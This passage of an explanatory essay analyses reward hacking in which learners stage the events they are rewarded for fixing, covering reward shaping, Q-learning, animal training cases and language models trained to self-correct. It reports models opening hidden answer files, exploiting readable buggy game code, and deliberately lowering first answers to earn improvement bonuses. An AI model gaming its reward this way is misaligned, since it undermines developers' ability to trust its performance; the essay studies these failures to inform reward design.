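This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus added, and Q* − Φ solves it. The bonus lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives this proof for a task whose main reward is a single bonus for success. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to the value of every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

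To apply this to the cleaning robot, remove the payment of 5 and give the clean floor a potential of b and the dirty floor a potential of 0. Spilling now earns a bonus of γ·0 − b = −b, and cleaning up earns γb one step later. Over the two steps, the robot's return is

−c − b + γ(γb) = −c − (1 − γ²)b

If it waits for two steps and the floor stays clean, each step earns γb − b, for a total of

(γb − b) + γ(γb − b) = −(1 − γ²)b

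The two results differ by exactly c. With b = 5 and γ = 0.9, spilling and cleaning yields −1.95, while waiting yields −0.95. Spilling leaves the robot worse off however large the designer makes b, because the bonus system penalizes the mess before it rewards the cleaning.

### The conditions on the theorem

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every step around a loop can carry a positive bonus, contrary to how people sometimes summarise the theorem, which is that an agent earns no bonus by going round a loop. For example, if all states have a potential of −10 and γ = 0.9, each step earns −9 + 10 = 1, wherever the agent goes. The discounted bonuses add up to 10 over an endless run under every policy, so no policy gains anything by looping.

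That argument assumes the run never ends. If reaching a goal stopped the run after a few steps, the agent would lose the remaining bonuses and have a reason to avoid the goal. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traces this problem to the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent ends up. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent receives a total of 100 + 10γ for ending in the first state and 1,000γ for ending in the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

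Grześ proves that setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops fixes the problem. Cancelling the bonus on the final move isn't enough, because the states just before the end could have equally misleading potentials. The rule also applies when a training run stops after a fixed number of steps, since whatever state the agent is in then counts as an ending. In the example with potentials of −10, the final step would earn 0 + 10 = 10, the same amount the agent would have collected by continuing forever.

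Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment. Course notes titled *Reward Shaping*, which trace an earlier form of the main result to Porteus in 1975, call the converse partial because it assumes that the environment's transitions are "complete". For example, a plain bonus of 5 for each cleaning is harmless if the robot can't make a mess, and the potential form is for designers who can't be sure of that.

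The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy quickly, even though shaping leaves that policy unchanged. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which bases its bonuses on a language model's judgements, warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and steer exploration away from the useful states.

A good potential approximates the return the agent could earn from each state under the best policy. Klassen notes that if it matched that return exactly, the best value obtainable from every state would become zero and learning would be easy. Ng and colleagues used an approximation in an experiment where an agent on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the steps from the start straight to the goal.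 If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 to −28 with the first flag, so the agent earns 8 for collecting it. If the agent could put the flag back, it would lose the same 8. The designer can therefore reward a countable event without giving the agent an incentive to repeat it, as long as the state records how many times the event has happened and when it is undone.

Many reward functions have no such protection. The rewards that language models wrote for *When LLM Reward Design Fails* leave out the discount correction and can include extra terms, such as penalties for stagnation, so the theorem does not apply to them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added shaping component gives the agent something new to exploit. It also cites work that trained language models with a score for each reasoning step and identified summing those scores as a main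 cause of reward hacking. Valuing an answer by its lowest future score instead greatly reduced the problem. Under that rule, the cleaning robot would have no reason to spill, because no number of cleanings could make up for the 1 point lost on its worst step.

### When the main reward pays for the wrong event

By the theorem, a policy that is best under the main reward alone remains best when a potential-based bonus is added. In the two-state office, the main reward is the payment of 5 for each cleaning. Suppose the designer keeps it and adds the potential-based bonus with b = 5 and γ = 0.9. Spilling and cleaning then comes to 2.55 over two steps, against −0.95 for waiting on a floor that stays clean. The gap is 3.5, the same as without the bonus, and the threshold is still 0.23, so the bonus does not discourage spilling.

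Removing the reward of 5 and keeping only the bonus would stop the spilling, but it would also leave the robot with no reason to clean. A robot that mops up a visitor's coffee receives γb at once, then loses (1 − γ)b on every step that the floor stays clean. If it stays clean forever, these losses eventually cancel the gain, and the robot's return is the same as if it had left the coffee on the floor. The reason to clean has to come from the main reward, and if that reward is given for each cleaning, it also gives the robot a reason to spill.

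Published accounts differ on whether the flaw in CoastRunners was in a bonus or in the main reward. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent received a shaping reward for hitting targets along the track, and this changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that players earned points by hitting targets and that the game did not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

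OpenAI describes the experiment first-hand and identifies the score as the main reward. While circling its lagoon, the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it outscored human players and scored higher than it could have by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore the better policy under its reward. Strictly speaking, the boat anticipated the targets rather than staging them, because they reappeared on their own and it only had to time its return.

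If Krakovna and colleagues were right that the boat had a main reward for finishing the race, the theorem would offer a fix. The designers would keep that reward and turn the points for targets into a potential that rises when the boat knocks one over and falls when it reappears. The boat would then gain nothing by circling the lagoon. According to OpenAI, however, there was no reward for finishing, so the designers would first have had to add one.

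Even with the right form of bonus, a designer may have to reward the whole task separately. In the boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the boat earned points by backing off an arrow tile and driving onto it again. With bonuses derived from a potential based on the boat's position, it would gain nothing from this trick. But a lap ends on the tile where it began, so eight steps around the track would earn the same total bonus as eight steps back and forth. To give the boat a reason to drive laps, the main reward has to depend on completed laps, so something in the environment has to count them.

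## How a learner comes to stage events without foresight

At the start of training, the robot in the two-state office has no information that spilled coffee leads to reward. It can still learn to tip over a cup whenever the floor is clean, using a calculation that never extends more than one step ahead.

### Learning a value from the next state

*Temporal-difference learning* keeps an estimate V(s) of the return that follows from each state s, known as the state's value, and corrects it after every step. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, one step of the future has become fact. That usually makes r + γV(s′) a better estimate than V(s) was. The gap between them is the *prediction error*:

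δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Training moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The *learning rate*, α, is a number between 0 and 1. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Lee, uses the example of predicting how long a drive home will take. Temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction as soon as the next one is available, instead of waiting until the driver is home to correct them all. It needs no model of the roads.

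Dopamine neurons behave much like the prediction error. At first they respond when an animal gets an unexpected reward, as Suri and Schultz (2001) explain in *Temporal Difference Model Reproduces Anticipatory Neural Activity*. Once a signal has preceded the reward many times, they respond to the signal instead. Producing the signal would then be valuable to an animal that believed the reward would follow. Pavlov's dog could not ring the bell, but a cleaning robot can produce its own signal, a spill, by tipping over a cup.

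### Six steps in the office

*Q-learning* applies the same correction to actions. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe it as a gradual improvement of the agent's estimates of how good each action is in each state. For an action a in state s, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum means that a state is worth as much as its best action.

The office robot needs only three of these numbers, for mopping a dirty floor, waiting on a clean floor and spilling on a clean floor, and all three start at 0. As before, mopping gives a reward of 5, spilling gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. The learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves the value of the action just taken halfway to the target shown in the table, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). This rate is high, but it makes the changes easy to see. The robot usually takes the action with the highest value and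 occasionally picks one at random.

| Step | What happens | Target | Mopping | Waiting | Spilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot waits, and a visitor spills coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The robot mops | 5 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The robot tips over a cup at random | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 4 | The robot mops | 5.56 | 4.03 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 5 | The robot tips over a cup because spilling now has the highest value | 2.63 | 4.03 | 0 | 1.63 |
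| 6 | The robot mops | 6.46 | 5.25 | 0 | 1.63 |

Mopping gains value first, at step 2. This makes a dirty floor worth 2.50, since mopping is the best action there. At step 3, the robot loses 1 by tipping over a cup, but the floor is now dirty and that state is worth 2.50, so spilling gains value too. The robot has not yet earned any reward from a mess of its own. It learned the value of a dirty floor by cleaning up after a visitor, which is the job its designer gave it.

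The order of events affects how quickly this happens. If the robot had tipped over a cup before it first mopped, a dirty floor would still have been worth 0, and the value of spilling would have fallen to −0.5. The robot would then have preferred waiting, and to change that preference it would have needed to do some mopping and then spill at random a second time.

With more practice the values approach 21.6 for mopping, 18.4 for spilling and 16.9 for waiting. Waiting has such a high value because that value includes the rewards from acting optimally afterwards, which means spilling on the next clean step. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning reaches the correct values with probability 1 if it stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, with a learning rate that shrinks suitably over time. In this office, γ is far above the threshold at which spilling becomes worth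 more than waiting, so under these conditions the theorem guarantees that the robot will come to prefer spilling.

Each update uses only the current state, the action, the reward and the next state. The robot has no representation of the designer or of what the reward is for. It doesn't store the fact that spilling leads to a dirty floor, only a number for how well spilling has turned out. Renaming the three actions A, B and C would not change the numbers.

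The same kind of update can produce much longer sequences of behaviour. In his 1992 introduction to a journal issue on reinforcement learning, Sutton reported that a backgammon program trained by temporal-difference learning played as well as expert humans, even though its rewards were delayed.

### What has to be in place

A learner without foresight must produce the precursor at least once before it has any reason to. A robot that picks between waiting and spilling at random on one step in ten, and otherwise waits, tips over a cup on about one clean step in twenty. But if making a mess takes five particular actions in a row, and the robot has ten actions to choose from at every step, random choice produces a mess once in 100,000 attempts, and training may end before that happens. The robot may also never discover spilling if its training starts from recordings of careful human cleaners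 and allows little variation. A clumsy arm makes the discovery more likely, because the robot can also learn from accidental spills.

Credit for the reward must also reach the spill, but the update above passes value back only one step each time the robot goes through the sequence. If ten steps separate the spill from the mopping, the robot has to go through them about ten times before the value of spilling starts to rise, and until then each spill only lowers it. Visitors' messes help here too, because mopping them gives value to the later steps in the sequence.

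Suri and Schultz speed up learning with *eligibility traces*, slowly fading records of recent events that let a single prediction error correct the values of earlier events as well. They simulated a signal followed 5 seconds, or 50 time steps, later by a reward. At their usual discount factor of 0.99 per step, the reward keeps about 60 per cent of its value over that interval. Traces make no difference under *myopic training*, in which an action gets no credit for rewards that arrive in later steps. The spill also gets no credit if every training run stops before the mopping.

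Finally, the reward must not depend on who caused the precursor. If the robot could tell its own messes from visitors' messes and received the reward of 5 only for mopping up visitors' messes, spilling would not increase its total reward.

Changing the reward may not stop the robot from spilling if it observes only whether the floor is clean or dirty. Q-learning then learns a single value for mopping, averaged over all messes, and uses it to update the value of spilling. While visitors make most of the messes, this average stays close to the reward for mopping a visitor's mess, so the robot tips over cups even though doing so has never brought it a reward. As its own messes accumulate, the average falls and the robot stops. Visitors' messes then raise the average, and the robot may start spilling again. The designer can prevent this by letting the robot observe who made each mess, or by crediting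 each spill with the rewards that actually followed it.

### Agents that plan or have read about exploits

An agent that plans with a model of its environment doesn't need to discover the precursor by accident. If its model predicts that tipping a cup makes a mess and that mopping a mess brings a reward of 5, it can plan a spill without ever having spilled anything. It also doesn't need repeated passes to carry credit back from the reward to the precursor, although the reward must still fall within the period it plans for. Planning can fail when the model is wrong. A robot whose model doesn't link cups to messes would not plan a spill, while a trial-and-error learner could discover the link by accident. For both kinds of agent, the reward must also cover messes they make themselves, because a planner that expects no reward for mopping its own messes has no reason to make them.

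Language models can also get the idea of staging rewarded events from text. Their training data includes internet discussions of reward hacking, and a model working as an agent may be able to read its environment's source code. Dharna and colleagues argue that these models' abilities can "supercharge" the failures researchers already knew from trial-and-error learners.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games to see whether language models would use them. In one experiment, the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. A file containing the answer was hidden in a file system they could search. Three models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they opened the file. After opening it once, they almost always did so again. Two other models never opened it in this set-up.

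Opening an answer file is cheating but not staging, and the experiment did not train the models. It is relevant to staging only for what it shows about discovery, which took some exploration even for models that had presumably read about exploits. The repeated cheating is less informative, because a model that remembers where the file is doesn't need to search again, and some runs may have involved a stronger tendency to cheat from the start.

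Roth and colleagues also left a bug in the rules of some games and put the faulty source code where the models could read it. On average, the twelve models exploited the bug in 34.8 per cent of three-game runs, compared with 12.7 per cent for hidden answers. The games differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reading code. But an agent that can read how its reward works can find a loophole before ever triggering it.

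### Animals that bring about their own rewards

Researchers have long used the same mathematics for animals and machines. Barto et al. (1990) took a temporal-difference model of classical conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov studied, and treated it as a computational method for engineering problems. So we would expect an animal to stage an event if it can cause that event and people reward it for responding to it.

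Dog trainers warn about an *accidental behaviour chain* of this kind. A dog jumps up at a visitor, and the owner tells it to get down and gives it a treat for obeying. The owner means to reward getting down, but the dog can only get down if it has jumped up first. Getting down gains value, then the command that precedes it, then the jump that prompts the command. This is practical advice rather than an experimental finding, and a dog may also jump because it likes visitors. The reward-removal test would help show whether the dog jumps because of the treats.

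The best-known case in a trained animal is probably Kelly, a bottlenose dolphin at Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport, Mississippi. *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* (Eveleth, Hakai Magazine, 2018) tells her story largely through Tim Hoffland, who became director of training there in 1991. The trainers gave the dolphins fish for bringing them litter from the pool, and a large piece earned no more fish than a small one. When Kelly found litter and no trainer was around, she hid it under a rock, and she later brought small pieces to the trainers whenever she saw them. Staff noticed that she often went straight to the bottom of the pool, and they found the pile when they drained the pool to replace some glass.

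Eveleth mentions small pieces of litter but doesn't say that Kelly tore them off to get more fish, as a popular version of the story claims. Tearing one bag into five pieces would create four more things to trade, whereas hiding litter only keeps a precursor in the pool until someone is there to reward its removal. This makes Kelly more like the StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recover than like a robot that spills coffee.

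The evidence for Kelly's behaviour is a trainer's first-hand recollection and the pile of litter under the rocks. Only the staff's observations of Kelly link the pile to a strategy. Nobody seems to have recorded how often she hid things or tested what she would do if she stopped getting fish.

Eveleth sees signs of planning, delayed gratification and even concealment. Ted Turner, a vice president at the resort in the Bahamas where Kelly later lived, rejects such readings of her behaviour in general and attributes it to her history of reinforcement. Such a history could, in principle, produce hoarding. If Kelly once left a bag under a rock and later came across it while a trainer was watching, going back to the rock would gain value, and then so would leaving things there. But hours may pass between hiding a bag and getting a fish, so the explanation works best if Kelly remembered that something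 was under the rock, because that memory could link the hiding to the later reward.

A case from Marineland, in Ontario, is better documented. Newswise's *Crafty Killer Whales Demonstrate Cultural Learning* reports that Michael Noonan, a professor of animal behaviour, watched a four-year-old orca spit fish onto the surface of its tank, sink out of sight and lunge at any gull that came for the bait. Noonan videotaped some of the early ambushes, according to Science News' *Getting the Gull*. The orca repeatedly brought about the precursor to its catch, a gull within reach, but it was not gaming a designer's reward, because no one had set it a task.

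Other orcas took up baiting, starting with the inventor's half-brother. In ABC News' *Scientists Discover How Killer Whales Learn to Hunt*, Noonan says that the two caught a gull about once every 20 days. A calf later copied its mother, although it was still nursing and didn't eat fish or gulls. Its behaviour looked the same as the adults', but no catch had rewarded it, and this suggests it was copying rather than staging. Imitation can therefore lead to the first attempt that a solitary learner has to make by chance.

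### Pigeons and superstition

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of his eight birds developed clear habits. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be doing something when the food appeared, tended to do it again, and was then more likely to be doing it at the next delivery. After the food stopped, one bird that had learned to hop from side to side did so more than 10,000 times before it largely gave up.

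On Skinner's account, the pigeons' habits existed because reward followed them, which meets half of the definition of staging. But the habits were not staging, because they did not bring about the food. As Skinner pointed out, it would have arrived just as often if the pigeons had done nothing.

Q-learning can go wrong in the way Skinner described. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 5 on every step whatever it does, all its values start at 0, and it always takes the action with the highest value. The first action it chooses gains value while the others stay at 0, so it repeats that action forever. Occasional random choices break this habit, because the agent learns that the other actions bring the same reward. They don't stop the cleaning robot from spilling, because waiting really does bring less reward.

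It is doubtful whether Skinner's pigeons learned this way. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between deliveries. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged about 8 seconds. Soon after eating, they turned, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, and these activities differed from bird to bird. All four eventually came to spend the later part of the interval pecking, usually at the wall with the food opening, until the food came.

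Skinner's account implies that whatever a bird does most often just before food should grow stronger. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly held their heads in the food opening, which was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. Pecking later replaced this behaviour abruptly. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked in the earlier ones. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result a direct contradiction of Skinner's account. Steele also writes that the other five pigeons made a similar transition. This overstates the evidence, because two of the six birds in the study never received free food.

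Staddon and Simmelhag interpreted most of the pecking as anticipation. Food makes pigeons peck, and once the birds could predict when it was due, they began pecking before it arrived. The timing of pecks on the varying schedule supports this. That schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had gone 13 seconds without food would wait at least 8 more, and two birds pecked slightly less at around that time. Staddon and Simmelhag did not think anticipation explained every case, since pigeons in other laboratories had kept up different habits for long periods.

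Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, found a different habit but also concluded that chance was not the cause. In their first experiment, four pigeons received food every 15 seconds. Accidental rewards should have produced different habits in different birds, but all four soon behaved almost identically, mostly bobbing their heads, stepping from side to side and bumping their breasts against the wall with the food hopper. None of them pecked that wall, which counts against the idea that pigeons are only directing their eating movements at the place where food is due. When Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the floor of a large chamber, pigeons circled it as if foraging on the ground. They concluded that regular food brings out parts of the species' natural feeding behaviour, and that the surroundings influence which parts appear.

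Anticipatory pecking can persist even when it prevents the reward. Staddon and Simmelhag describe an experiment by Williams and Williams (1969) in which a key lit up for a few seconds before food arrived. Pigeons kept pecking the key even though a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food on that occasion.

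## Language models rewarded for correcting themselves

A language model rewarded for correcting its own answers must first make an error to earn the reward. Most of these errors are accidents. The model would be staging errors if training made them more common because correcting them earns a reward.

### Two attempts and a bonus

Language models have often been poor at checking their own work. When researchers at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to review its answers to MATH, a set of maths problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second. It changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method for training models to correct themselves better.

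In SCoRe, the model answers a problem and then receives an instruction that "there might be an error in the solution above" and that it should correct any error. The instruction is the same for right and wrong answers, so the model has to decide whether to change anything. During training, a checker scores the two attempts as r₁ and r₂, each 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not. The model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone, which on the training problems can earn as much as learning to correct. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps first answers close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement, so the reward for the second attempt becomes

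r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

with α = 10. The second attempt earns 11 for repairing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong and −10 for spoiling a right one.

### The credit that reaches the first attempt

Whether this bonus encourages staged errors depends on how much of it training credits to the first attempt. If γ discounts the second attempt's reward once, the return from the first attempt is

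r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

Kumar and colleagues do not discuss staged errors. The formula and the figures below are arithmetic on their published reward.

| First answer, second answer | γ = 1, α = 10 | γ = 0.8, α = 1 | γ = 0, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 11 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | −9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

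When γα is greater than 1, the factor in front of r₁ is negative. With full credit for later rewards, a model that is right twice gets a total reward of 2, and a model that is wrong and then right gets 11. A model that could already solve a problem would get the most reward by giving a wrong answer first and correcting it when asked.

A learner without foresight could easily pick up this behavior. Language models already make mistakes, so they don't have to discover them by luck, and the reward comes only one attempt later. If training samples several solutions to the same problem, some will probably have a wrong first answer followed by a right second one. Each of those wrong first answers gets a credit of 11, which makes the model more likely to give it again.

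A mistake can also make the right answer harder to reach. Let q_R be the chance of a right second answer after a right first one, and q_W the chance after a wrong one. At γ = 1 and α = 10, a right first answer is worth 11q_R − 9 on average and a wrong one is worth 11q_W. The wrong one is worth more if

q_R − q_W < 9/11

or about 0.82. In other words, the mistake pays unless it cuts the chance of a right second answer by more than 82 percentage points.

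SCoRe's results give a rough idea of these chances. On MATH, the trained model repaired 14.5 per cent of its wrong first answers and kept 97.7 per cent of its right ones. At γ = 1, a right first answer would be worth 1.7 and a wrong one 1.6. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a trained version of Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired about 32 per cent and kept about 94 per cent, which would make a right first answer worth 1.4 and a wrong one 3.5. A staged error could probably earn more than either calculation suggests, because the problems a model gets wrong are mostly too hard for it, and a mistake on a problem it could solve would be easier to repair.

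The bonus resembles a potential-based one, with a potential of 10 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But a potential-based bonus would also give 10 for a right first answer, because the potential rises there too. At γ = 1, being right twice would then earn 12 and correcting a mistake 11, so the model would no longer earn more by staging a mistake. This change would also defeat the purpose of the bonus, which Kumar and colleagues meant to make learning to correct more attractive than learning to be right at once and change nothing. If training credits a bonus like theirs to the first attempt, it also favours a wrong first attempt that the model can then correct.

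SCoRe avoids the problem because, in all their main experiments, Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own immediate reward, which they describe as equivalent to γ = 0. The first attempt earns r₁ and gains nothing from a later repair. When the model writes its second answer, r₁ is already fixed, so the bonus makes a right second answer count eleven times as much. This myopic training removes the incentive to stage errors. It doesn't guarantee that the bonus leaves first answers unchanged, because the same network writes both attempts and a change in one can affect the other.

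### SCoRe's results

SCoRe raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent, and second-attempt accuracy reached 64.4 per cent. A version that Kumar and colleagues trained without the bonus also scored 60.0 per cent on the first attempt, but only 62.6 per cent on the second. The bonus therefore seems to have improved the model's corrections without lowering first-attempt accuracy. A version trained on single attempts scored slightly higher on the first attempt, at 61.8 per cent, but the bonus cannot explain that gap because removing it does not change the first-attempt score.

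On HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7 to 64.6 per cent. Staging would produce a pattern like this, but the fall is two of HumanEval's 164 problems, and training did not reward the first attempt for repairs made in the second.

Kumar and colleagues also tried passing credit back, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, to see whether it would encourage correction, but the model again learned to leave its first answer alone. Staging is not expected under the formula with these values, because being right twice earns 1.8 and correcting a mistake earns 1.6. A test for staging would need γα well above 1. With γ = 0.8 and α = 10, for example, a corrected mistake would earn 8.8, while being right twice would still earn 1.8. They report no run with γα that high.

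### Small models that lowered their first scores

A later experiment did credit the first answer with the improvement that followed. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trained models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs and then revise them. Each program's score is the share of its test cases that it passes. Training credits both attempts with a single reward:

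(r₂ − r₁) + γr₁

Here γ sets how much the first score counts and has nothing to do with delay. Setting it to 0 in SCoRe removes the incentive to stage errors, but setting it to 0 here rewards only improvement, which is the most dangerous version of the reward.

Cho and colleagues warned that a model trained on improvement alone might degrade its first answer to inflate the difference. When they ran the training with γ = 0, they found that the model often increased the difference "by deliberately decreasing" the first score. This is the closest thing to a direct observation of staged errors in a language model. They also trained with other values of γ and attribute the decline to γ = 0.

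The evidence doesn't fully support the word "deliberately". A falling score during training doesn't show how many of the spoiled programs the model went on to repair, or whether the model represented the later reward, though the causal reading of staging doesn't require that it did. The models were also very small, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a large one.

For their main experiments, Cho and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which makes the reward r₂ − 0.5r₁. A program that passes every test on both attempts earns 0.5, and one that fails every test and then passes them all earns 1, so in principle the reward still favours making a mistake first. Yet the first answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest Qwen model they used, did not collapse. Its first-attempt accuracy on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, rose from 9.0 to 45.0 per cent. The starting figure exaggerates the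 gain, because the model had scored 43.8 per cent before some preparatory training, with three worked examples in its prompt.

A likely explanation is that the model was bad at repairs. After training, it repaired 20 per cent of its wrong programs and kept 96 per cent of its right ones. At those rates, a right first answer is worth 0.46 on average with γ = 0.5 and −0.04 with γ = 0, while a wrong one is worth 0.20 in both cases. This arithmetic fits both outcomes, though it treats programs as simply right or wrong and uses rates from the finished model. If it is correct, γ = 0.5 would no longer be safe for a model that could repair more than about 46 per cent of its mistakes.

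SCoRe's first answers received no credit for later rewards, which is the simpler explanation for why they did not collapse. Cho and colleagues instead attribute this to the penalty that keeps first answers close to the original model's. But Kumar and colleagues introduced that penalty to stop the two attempts from changing together, and they used the strong version in the first stage of training, before there was any bonus.

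Cho and colleagues print an example in which the tests call a function named test_duplicate, but the model's first program names it contains_duplicate. The program fails even though its logic is right, and the second attempt corrects the name. Cho and colleagues present this as an ordinary mistake, and nothing suggests otherwise. But a model that had learned to stage errors would benefit from choosing ones like it, which lose the whole first score and can be fixed by changing one word.

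A model can be trained to correct itself without an extra reward for improvement. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, train a model to alternate between solving a problem and checking its solution, until a solution passes the check. Each correct solution earns 1 and each accurate check earns 1. The returns for solving and checking are separate, so a solver that makes a mistake and then corrects it earns no more than one that is right at once. Adding the two roles' rewards together would restore the incentive to make a mistake first. A correct solution and an accurate check would earn 2, while a wrong solution followed by a correct one, each accurately checked, would earn 3.

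### A model that argues with itself

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) describe the exploit most fully in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. Their method, Self-Disagreement, trains a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge whether the opposing answer is correct and then give a final answer. They want the model to keep a correct answer when the challenge is wrong and to abandon a wrong answer when the challenge is right. In cases where it should have kept its answer, the open model Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3 per cent of the time before training and 88.9 per cent after.

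In an appendix on reward hacking, Abbasloo and Cheng note that their training rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer, so the model could give worse first answers to always have something to correct. They write that "the exploit is real and has been observed in this codebase". They don't say how often it happened, in which model or under which version of the reward. The report is first-hand, but without a rate or an example, readers can't judge how serious the exploit was.

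Their published reward can be written as

βc_S + 0.4c_v + c_T − penalties

Here c_T is 1 if the first answer is right, c_S is 1 if the final answer is right, and c_v is 1 if the model judges the challenge correctly. The factor β is 2 if the first answer and the challenge are both wrong, and 1 otherwise. The model loses 0.5 if it gives up a right answer, and also if it ends on a wrong answer when the challenge was right. The table assumes that the model judges the challenge correctly and formats its answers properly.

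| First answer | Challenge | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.1 |

Training optimises the first and final answers together, so the first answer gets credit for what follows. The model earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 for giving a right answer and keeping it, and at most 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 for giving a wrong answer and repairing it against a wrong challenge, so staging an error can never earn more than answering correctly and keeping the answer.

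The model also can't count on the case that produces a tie. During training, the challenge had the right answer to 38 per cent of the questions that the model first answered wrongly, and a repair then earns only 1.4. At that rate, even a model that repaired every mistake would average about 2.0. Repairs against a wrong challenge are rare, because neither the model nor the challenge has supplied the right answer. The trained Qwen3-8B made them about 4 per cent of the time, though many of those questions were presumably too hard for it.

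The model also had plenty of natural errors to learn from. Abbasloo and Cheng selected questions that the untrained model answered correctly between 5 and 60 per cent of the time, so that corrections would be common. The model has few right answers to spoil on questions it usually gets wrong.

It is therefore odd that the exploit appeared at all. It may have arisen under an earlier reward, but the paper doesn't establish this. In one variant that Abbasloo and Cheng tested, staging a correction can earn more than keeping a right answer. This variant gives 0.5 for a right first answer instead of 1, and adds 0.3 for a correction that the model makes by itself. Keeping a right answer then earns 1.9, while correcting a wrong one despite a wrong challenge earns 2.7. First-answer accuracy was 70.6 per cent in that variant and 71.0 per cent under the published reward. The difference is one question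 out of 327, from a single training run of each, so there is no sign that the model exploited the higher reward, perhaps because such corrections seldom succeed.

### How far the checks go

Abbasloo and Cheng check for the exploit mainly by measuring first-answer accuracy, which did not fall in their dialectical versions when they compared them at the same point in training. They call this "a control and not a result", because training raises first-answer accuracy in every version, including one that rewards only the first answer. Staging can also go undetected when accuracy rises, if accuracy would have risen further without it.

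Comparing a model's error rate with that of a version trained only to answer correctly partly addresses this problem. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B got 55.6 per cent of its first answers right after training with Self-Disagreement and 54.1 per cent after training for accuracy alone. For Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, the figures were 36.9 and 37.0 per cent. Widespread staging would probably have made first answers noticeably less accurate than under accuracy-only training, but the extra training on hard questions could offset a few staged errors.

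A decline in some skill during training wouldn't prove staging either. When Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B for accuracy alone, its first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6 to 71.4 per cent, but the rate at which it abandoned right answers when challenged also rose, from 31.8 to 38.9 per cent. The model wasn't rewarded for abandoning them, so training for one skill had apparently let another get worse.

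Their remaining checks test for different shortcuts. The final answer matched the challenger's in 39 to 42 per cent of cases when training rewarded the model for judging the challenge, compared with 69 per cent when it rewarded only the first answer. This suggests that the model does not gain by simply copying the challenger's answer. Badly formatted answers were rare. Neither check would detect a model that made a mistake on purpose and then corrected it without help.

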